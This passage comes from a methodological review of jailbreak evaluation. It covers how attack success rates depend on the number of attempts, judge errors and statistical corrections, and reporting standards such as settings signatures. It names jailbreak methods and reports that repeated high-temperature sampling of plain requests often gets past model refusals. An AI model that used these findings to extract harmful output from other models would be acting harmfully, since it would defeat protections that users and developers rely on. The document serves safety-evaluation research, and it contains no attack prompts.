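Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack on 100 requests, collecting 49 replies with each setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of single replies succeeded, except at the highest temperatures, where the rate changed. Generation Exploitation may therefore have a lower single-reply success rate than GCG's 31%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. When they counted the attack as successful if at least one of the 49 replies succeeded, the measured rate rose with temperature.

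This happens because requests differ in how often they succeed. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether the tester allows one attempt or 49. Now suppose that at a higher temperature 16 requests always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and 4 never succeed. The average success rate for a single reply is still 20%, but about 90% of requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts. The smaller 7B model showed a clearer rise in single-reply success with temperature, so for that model the settings had some effect apart from the number of attempts.

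Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would try 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces along the way and count a success if any of them works. Defenders of Huang and colleagues could argue that computation matters more than the number of replies, since GCG needs a lot of computation at each step. Nguyen and colleagues likewise point out that the same number of replies can take different amounts of computation. Success for a given amount of computation is a reasonable thing to measure, but researchers who want to compare attacks this way have to measure how much computation each attack uses and set the same limit for both.

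### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests and the same judge throughout. DeepInception, which hides a request inside a science-fiction story, had a 32% success rate with one reply per request. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request had a 64% success rate with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%.

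The reversal doesn't show which attack is better. The number of replies may not be its only cause, because rewording also lost four of its five starting points. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. DeepInception's result shows why a reader can't use the formula above to convert one kind of rate into another. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would give 85%, well above the observed 66%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, and a reader can't tell how many from a single overall rate.

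*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the number of attempts in the name of the measure, using ASR@1 for one attempt and ASR@N for N. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to add to a request. The random attack had the higher rate by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 its rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to the HarmBench classifier.

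They also found a way to estimate the rate for many attempts from a smaller test, provided that the tester records how often each request succeeds. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the differences between requests. Its parameter α describes how quickly the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts already made. If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 90%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points, because it treats any request that failed 100 times as one that will never succeed. The fitted curve applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it, so it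 cannot convert a rate from another paper that reports only the total.

### Asking again as a baseline

Papers that introduce an attack usually report how often the plain requests succeed, to show what the attack adds. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the plain requests, and the best jailbreak raised the rate to 88%.

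Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate rose to 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model. If the figures are comparable, repeating the plain requests worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak and better than most. Researchers who claim that a new jailbreak works should therefore show that it beats the same number of plain attempts.

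The two studies used different judges, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, so the 83% is only a rough benchmark for the 88%. The 83% may also be too high. Chouldechova and colleagues graded with the classifier that Huang and colleagues had released, which Nguyen and colleagues also used in a similar experiment. There, Llama 2 7B answered 50 unaltered requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program Ollama. The classifier gave a success rate of 80%, but a judge following the StrongREJECT rubric gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

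Even by the lower figures, repetition alone raised the success rate on this model from zero to about half. With one reply per request, none of the three graders that Nguyen and colleagues used counted any plain request as a success. A rate based on many attempts is a sensible measure of risk when users can keep asking, provided the researcher says how many attempts it allows.

### Counting only consistent successes

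A tester can also use the opposite rule and count a jailbreak only if it succeeds on every attempt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, propose this rule to separate dependable jailbreaks from lucky ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. The table shows how much the success rate for the same attack can differ between the rules.

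| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 392 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 32% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 98% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of a single one, lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups. The rate for PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate did not change.

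They conclude that rates based on a single verdict are too high, but their results show only that the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. Requiring ten verdicts did not lower the rate at all when the judge's temperature was zero. A perfect grader would give the same rate under either rule in this experiment. A reply that a judge flags nine times out of ten may well be harmful, in which case the stricter rule misses a real success. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

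The judge's temperature had the largest effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered rates by 15 to 54 points. The biggest drop was for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, which fell from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. Changing the tested model's temperature moved rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. These figures may come from only 10 prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a test set of 10 prompts in one passage and 1,000 in another, and the rates quoted here are all even numbers, as they would be with 10 prompts run five times each.

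Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove randomness from a model's replies. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. A test that makes one attempt per request can therefore give a different attack success rate when it is rerun with the same settings.

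### Are the test prompts harmful?

Two attack success rates can use the same counting rule and still fail to measure safety if the requests are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies prohibit. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one in the adult content category that asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

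They then checked all ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as generate campaign materials for different groups, but don't give the details it would need. Llama 3 answered some of these by asking for more information. It refused the one clear violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

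A model that refused only that request and answered the other nine would score 90% with a grader that checks for compliance. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Even with a grader that applied the policy perfectly, a model that complied with all ten requests would score only 10% and look safe if the grader judged the borderline answers permissible.

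This check covers one category, and Chouldechova and colleagues classified the requests themselves. Someone who reads the ban on "facilitating" political campaigning more broadly could count most of the borderline requests as violations. The result is good evidence against the published conclusion about political activities, but it is not an estimate of how many of the 160 requests are harmless.

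Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult content requests may just be easier to get past its safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept the comparison if each set of requests represented what real users ask, since the two rates would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

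### How far the comparison with BLEU goes

Researchers have also used the name BLEU for several quantities. Post gives the example of some Arabic and Chinese test sets, where having four reference translations per sentence pushed BLEU scores into the high 40s. Readers who saw only the scores thought that systems translated these languages unusually well. Gros and colleagues found so many versions of BLEU in research on code comments that they labeled them separately, such as BLEU-DC for one that averages sentence scores and BLEU-FC for one that pools the whole test set.

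Papers also use the same term for different attack success rates. In Chu and colleagues' paper, "Top-1" is the share of requests on which at least one of several attempts succeeded. In the paper that introduced the attack GPTFuzzer, it is the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. Suppose an attack uses two templates on 100 requests, and one works on requests 1 to 40 and the other on requests 31 to 70. The first definition gives 70% and the second gives 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation, much as Post found with BLEU.

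The parallel with BLEU is weaker here because changing the number of attempts changes what an attack success rate measures. Splitting off punctuation changes how BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and its reference, but researchers who make different choices are usually still trying to measure the same thing. Allowing 392 attempts instead of one changes the question from how often a reply is harmful to whether a persistent user will eventually get a harmful reply. Both questions are legitimate, so there is no single correct number of attempts. Even if two researchers fully disclose their counting rules, their rates may not be comparable.

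Old attack success rates are also harder to correct than BLEU scores, which anyone with the saved texts can recompute. A researcher who collected only one reply per request cannot work out the success rate for 392 attempts without collecting more replies, although the single-attempt rate can be worked out from 392 saved replies. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate at several numbers of attempts, which would let readers compare attacks at whichever number matters to them.

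### Testing to find examples

One objection is that red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is often not meant to measure anything. If a tester finds one way to make a model give dangerous instructions, the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to tests whose success rates someone might compare.

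In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), a researcher at the security firm APIsec, calculates how well a test of 520 requests can distinguish a true harmful-reply rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A test with no harmful replies is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so it is weak evidence of safety. A test with one harmful reply is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is slightly stronger evidence for the higher rate.

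The balance changes when harm is more common. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test with no harmful replies is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence for that rate. A single harmful reply also favors the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher one. A striking example can therefore mislead people about how often a model fails, even though it proves that failure is possible. These calculations assume that results for different requests are independent, which they may not be if many requests are similar.

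Whether a model can produce a particular harmful reply is a separate question. If the grader rarely raises false alarms, one reproduced example is nearly enough to show that it can, while hundreds of refusals are only weak evidence that it can't. A high attack success rate adds little to this. Kaur points out that if an attack works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike, its result doesn't help the tester tell which kind of model they have. The papers that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, by Huang and colleagues and Chu and colleagues, also can't be defended as only looking for examples, because both used their rates to rank attacks.

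## Correcting scores for grader error

Grader mistakes can make attack success rates misleading, even when two testers count successes in the same way. A researcher who uses human labels to measure how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate the rate that people would have found by reading every reply. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

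### How errors change a reported rate

Suppose a tester collects one reply per request, and a share a of the replies are harmful. The harmful replies that the grader flags contribute TPR × a to the reported rate. The harmless replies that it flags by mistake contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The identity explains why the judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example gives two equally safe systems different scores.

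| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes per 100 replies from either system. For A, it misses 12 harmful replies and flags 8 harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful replies is 4 points too low. For B, it misses 5 harmful replies and flags 15 harmless ones, so the rate is 10 points too high. B therefore appears 14 points less safe than A, and testing more requests would make researchers more confident in this false difference. Scores for two systems are not necessarily comparable just because the same judge graded both.

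If the judge's error rates were the same for both systems, the reported gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The systems would be in the right order on average, but the gap between them would look too small.

High accuracy does not prevent such distortions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can reverse a ranking when it grades models better than itself. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions and uses its own answers as the key. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and another gets the same 80 and 15 more. The first model matches the key on 95 questions and the second on only 85, because the judge marks a model wrong whenever it answers correctly where the judge was wrong. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3 70B had an accuracy of 79%, yet using its answers as the key put the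 ten leading models in a badly wrong order. In general, a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can overstate or understate a score by up to 5 points, so it could wrongly order two models less than 10 points apart.

Error rates can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks which add nonsense characters make models produce more garbled or invented replies, which judges often mistake for successes. Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies that contained only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, because their judge had flagged them as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack, which jailbreak papers rarely do.

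### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the identity for a gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The numerator subtracts the rate that the grader would give a completely harmless model, and dividing by the denominator rescales the remainder to the full range. The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false difference disappears. The correction works only if the grader flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones.

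Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Their paper is about marking answers right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for classifying replies as harmful or harmless.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation. The judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the same rates as for system B. At these rates, the raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. For each of 21 values of the true accuracy, they simulated 10,000 experiments with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except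 at a few values, while the corrected intervals came close to 95% at all 21.

The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

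The correction estimates the rate that the human labellers would have given. If a convincing but false answer fools the labellers too, the corrected rate still includes it as harmful. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a strong assumption for safety tests.

The formula also applies to single replies. If a request counts as a success when any one of its replies is flagged, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of replies, so researchers need error rates for whole requests instead.

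### Multiplying by precision

Some safety researchers use a simpler remedy and multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends publishing this figure beside the raw one, and Schwinn and colleagues used it to compare attacks. The product is the share of all replies that the judge flagged correctly:

ASR × precision = TPR × a

Multiplying each system's raw rate by the judge's precision, which is 83% for system A and 75% for system B, gives corrected rates of 38% and 45%. Both are below the true rate of 50% because this correction removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. For system A, the corrected rate is further from the truth than the raw rate of 46%. The corrected rates also still differ by seven points, although the true rates are equal.

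Multiplying the share of replies a grader flags by its precision is an adequate correction when recall is close to 1. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies and flagged 53% of all replies. Multiplying that 53% by the classifier's precision gives 44%, close to the 45% that people labelled harmful. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 8% of the same replies, which was already far too low, and the correction lowers that figure further. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

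Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so a researcher should not take it from a different test. Suppose the HarmBench classifier has the same error rates on a safer model with 10% harmful replies. It will flag about 24% of the replies, but only about 40% of those will be harmful. Multiplying 24% by the old precision of 83.5% gives an estimate of 20%, twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would return the correct 10%, since it uses the error rates rather than precision. Measuring precision on a labelled part of the same data, as Gao advises, avoids this problem but does not correct for harmful replies that the classifier misses.

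### Wider error bars

Removing bias increases random error. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.60 for both systems, multiplies the variance by 1/0.60², or about 2.8, and makes confidence intervals 1.7 times as wide. That is the cost even if the researcher knows the error rates exactly. Estimating them adds more uncertainty, as the variance formula used by Lee and colleagues shows:

variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

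Here n is the number of replies that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies in the calibration set.

For system A, 400 judged replies give a raw rate of 46%, plus or minus 4.9 points. If the judge's error rates are known, the corrected rate is 50%, plus or minus 8.1 points. If the researcher estimates those error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless human-labeled replies, the margin grows to 12.3 points. Because this judge is so inaccurate, the same number of human labels on randomly chosen replies would give a more precise estimate without the judge, at 50%, plus or minus 6.9 points.

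Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged outputs. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, its accuracy must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the corrected score is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and many well-defended models fall outside that range. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the conditions, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini met them.

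Choosing the calibration set carefully can narrow the intervals. Lee and colleagues first label about ten outputs of each class, then use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the classes. If a model rarely gives harmful replies, most of the labels should go to harmless ones, because the false positive rate then affects the result most.

### Prediction-powered inference

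The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the judge. But if people label a random sample of the tested model's replies, the labels are also direct evidence of how often the model gives harmful ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses them in this way. The judge grades a large set of replies and the small labelled sample, and the researcher corrects the judge's rate on the large set by its average error on the sample:

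estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge flags 46% of system A's replies in both sets and people label 50% of the sample as harmful, the estimate is 46% + 4% = 50%. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works, so its confidence intervals are valid even for a bad judge.

They may not be narrow, however. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions the intervals can be wider than those from the human labels alone. Its solution is to give the judge a weight λ:

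estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The researcher chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.4 for system A with 200 labelled replies and 400 unlabelled ones. The table applies each method's variance formula to this example.

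| Method, with 200 human labels | Expected estimate | Margin with 400 judged replies | Margin with unlimited judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 46% | ±4.9 points | ±0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±12.3 | ±9.2 |
| Human labels only | 50% | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±7.9 | ±6.2 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.0 | ±5.5 |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error with 400 replies, but with unlimited replies that margin shrinks to zero around an incorrect value. PPI++ is the best of the unbiased methods, but even with unlimited judging it narrows the margin from human labels by only 1.4 points.

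Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of those under test. For yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator they derive. The prediction-powered methods also performed better in their simulations.

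Another approach estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that best fit all the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version that constrains this search. This version can also divide the outputs into groups, which is useful if the judge grades some kinds of output less accurately than others.

### When the labelled replies differ from the test

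These methods make different assumptions about the labelled replies. Suppose a tester corrects system A's score using old labelled replies, only 20% of which were harmful. With the same error rates as before, the judge flags 28% of the old replies, so it appears to overstate harm by 8 points. The original form of prediction-powered inference subtracts those 8 points from system A's score of 46% and gives 38%, although the true rate is 50%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where true accuracy was 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set.

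This supports using Rogan–Gladen only if the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The correction would widen a false gap of 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this failure in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points.

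| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using shared error rates made the error in the raw scores about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4, and the confidence intervals wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma 3. Estimating the rates separately removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use, such as −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. It produced four intervals, two of them from versions with twice as many labels, and three of the four missed the true difference.

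The judges were bad at this task. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The judges did better in mathematics, where PPI++ came within 1.3 points of the true difference of 0.3. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other.

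Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before using the same error rates for different models. A large difference is a good sign that the models need separate rates, but a small difference doesn't show that shared rates are safe. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is 0.60 for both systems, yet using shared rates creates a false gap of 23 points. Researchers therefore need to compare the models' true positive rates and false positive rates separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes the figures needed to do so.

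### How many labels a judge can save

The main attraction of a judge is that it should reduce the amount of human labelling. Dorner and colleagues express the saving as a factor. A factor of two means that 100 human labels combined with a judge are as informative as 200 human labels alone. They prove that no unbiased method can exceed

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This assumes that people label a random sample and that the method has no other information about the replies. For system A, ρ² is 0.36 and the limit is about 1.6, so 200 human labels could be worth at most about 314.

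Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model answers correctly. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, which only human labels can reveal, and the factor is at most 1.8.

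In a safety test, the model's score is the share of its replies that are safe, so a judge cannot save more than half the labels if it makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful replies. For example, a judge that is wrong about 7% of replies faces this limit on a model that gives harmful replies 5% of the time, but could save far more labels on a model that gives them half the time. As models become safer, judges must become more accurate to save the same amount of labelling.

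In experiments, the savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as the true labels, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chaganty and colleagues, which used essentially the same method with the automatic text metrics of the time and improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

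A judge can save more if judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises to a factor of four. Asking the judge for probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts also helps. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, the factor rose slightly above two for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely raised the factor above two for leading models.

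### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

The corrections above estimate one rate at a time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, propose a statistical model that estimates the quality of the tested systems and the biases of the graders together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each mark as the result of several influences:

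underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

In the simplest case, the grader is coded as +1 for an LLM judge and −1 for a person, so 2β₁ measures how much more generous the judge is than the person. The difference between the two tested systems is 2β₂. For marks from 1 to 10, the model also estimates the cut-offs on the underlying score that separate each mark from the next, so it does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.

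The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each influence and their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for a wider audience, recommends this approach because evaluation data are often noisy or scarce. Researchers can use the same framework for yes/no verdicts or counts of mistakes, and the Institute has released free software for it.

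All of the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. In one, a person and a judge both mark the same 100 answers, half from each of two systems. The analysis finds that the judge is stricter than the person and that system A is better than system B, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. In another, two judges from different model families mark the answers, and the analysis checks for self-preference by adding a term for each combination of grader and system. The estimates suggest that each judge favours its own family, but the intervals overlap too much for a firm conclusion.

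These extra terms are needed when a judge's errors differ between systems. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, people would flag 50% of the replies from both systems, while the judge flags 46% of system A's and 60% of system B's. The simple formula assumes that the judge has the same bias for both systems. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, it would estimate that B gives harmful replies about seven percentage points more often than A. A term for each combination of grader and system can attribute this difference to the judge, but only if people have labelled enough replies from both systems. The framework therefore needs much the same human labels as the other corrections.

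Correcting for grader error can also help explain why graders disagree. In a simulated case with several people and automated judges, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest that the marks were useless. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity, alpha rose substantially. The graders had differed mostly in severity, and a constant difference in severity is easier to correct than random marking.

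Researchers can add answer length to the formula to test whether a judge prefers long answers. Correcting for length is riskier, because longer answers may really be better, so researchers need to check first whether people share the preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such corrections for finding the best answers in a group. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, and correcting for it made the results worse. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the correction reduced the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%, though the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may itself prefer long answers. The correction did help on LLM-Bar, where the human labels did not favour length.

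## Which text-evaluation practices carry over to safety benchmarks

Statistical corrections work only if researchers know which grader produced a score and have human labels to check it against. Translation researchers have developed practices that supply this information or make scores comparable in the first place. Some would work for safety benchmarks with little change. Others would be harder to apply because of problems translation researchers seldom faced, such as companies withdrawing judge models and outputs being too dangerous to publish.

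### A settings signature for judges

SacreBLEU's signature is a single string that lists the settings used to compute a BLEU score. Every field in Post's example has a rough counterpart for an LLM judge.

| SacreBLEU field | What it records | Counterpart for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| `c.mixed` | Capital letters kept | Any cleaning or shortening of replies before grading |
| `l.en-de` | English to German | Language of the requests and replies |
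| `#.1` | One reference per sentence | Number of verdicts per reply |
| `s.exp` | Method of smoothing zero counts | Treatment of replies that get no readable verdict |
| `t.wmt14` | Test set | Benchmark and its version |
| `tok.13a` | Rule for splitting text into tokens | Prompt and rubric |
| `v.1.2.10` | Software version | Dated version of the judge model, and version of the scoring code |

The sacreCOMET program prints a shorter string, such as `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`, which lists the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision (32 bits) and the COMET model. Zouhar and colleagues made the program detect installed versions semi-automatically, which helps expose accidental use of old software.

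A judge also has settings with no equivalent in SacreBLEU, including its temperature, the threshold for harm and the number of replies per request. A signature for an attack success rate could look like this invented example:

`ASR+b.demo1.2+l.en+n.10any+cut.512+j.judge-2026-09-15+p.4e1b90+temp.0+votes.1+thr.gt0.5+fail.safe+v.0.4`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `b.demo1.2`, `l.en` | Version 1.2 of a benchmark called Demo, in English |
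| `n.10any` | Ten replies per request, with one flagged reply enough for a success |
| `cut.512` | The judge sees only the first 512 tokens of each reply |
| `j.judge-2026-09-15` | Dated version of the judge model |
| `p.4e1b90` | Fingerprint of the full prompt, including the rubric and the definition of harm |
| `temp.0`, `votes.1` | Judge temperature of zero, one verdict per reply |
| `thr.gt0.5` | Scores above 0.5 count as harmful, and a score of exactly 0.5 does not |
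| `fail.safe` | A reply with no readable verdict counts as harmless |
| `v.0.4` | Version of the scoring code |

A prompt's fingerprint is a short code that software computes from its text. Changing one word changes the code, so readers can check whether two papers used the same prompt even if one research team keeps it private. Authors should still publish the prompt when they can, because nobody can rerun a judge with only the fingerprint.

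The closest existing proposal is *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of forms for documenting LLM judges. Researchers use them to report the model's family, version, size and date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompt and the scoring function. With at least 32 questions, the forms cover far more than a signature could, but researchers have to fill them in by hand, and translation researchers often left out even a string that SacreBLEU had printed for them. Evaluation software could print most of a judge's signature automatically, though no safety benchmark appears to do so yet. The nearest example is *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which ranks judges on how well they check the work of AI agents. It lists each judge's identifier, access date, thinking mode and token limit, and describes its leaderboard as a time-stamped snapshot.

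The access date matters because a company can offer a different model under the same name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, checked for such changes by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end.

A safety tester could do the same with stored replies but would need more of them, because a yes/no verdict gives less information than a detailed essay mark. If an update changes 5% of a judge's verdicts, a test with 12 replies has a 54% chance of missing the change. With 100 replies, the chance is below 1%.

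When a judge works through a checklist, the report should also state how many checks an output must pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output passes only if the judge answers "yes" to every check. Suppose an output meets all ten checks on a list and the judge gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the output passes only about 82% of the time. Requiring at least nine of the ten checks would give a much higher pass rate from the same judge answers.

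### A grader supplied with the benchmark

Authors who disclose their settings can still choose different ones. Researchers can avoid this by agreeing on one scoring program. Post took the idea from parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, where researchers adopted a shared program called evalb. Its settings file specifies details such as whether punctuation counts, and parsing researchers compared scores across papers for almost thirty years. SacreBLEU follows the same principle, and its users never handle the references.

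Some safety benchmarks also come with a grader.

| Benchmark or program | What its developers supply | Can outsiders rerun the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | Formula, text preparation and references | Yes |
| HarmBench | Weights of a classifier, and a fixed reply length | Yes |
| JailbreakBench | Prompt for Llama 3 70B, a model with public weights | Yes |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Grading by a private set of evaluator models, on hidden test prompts | Only through MLCommons |

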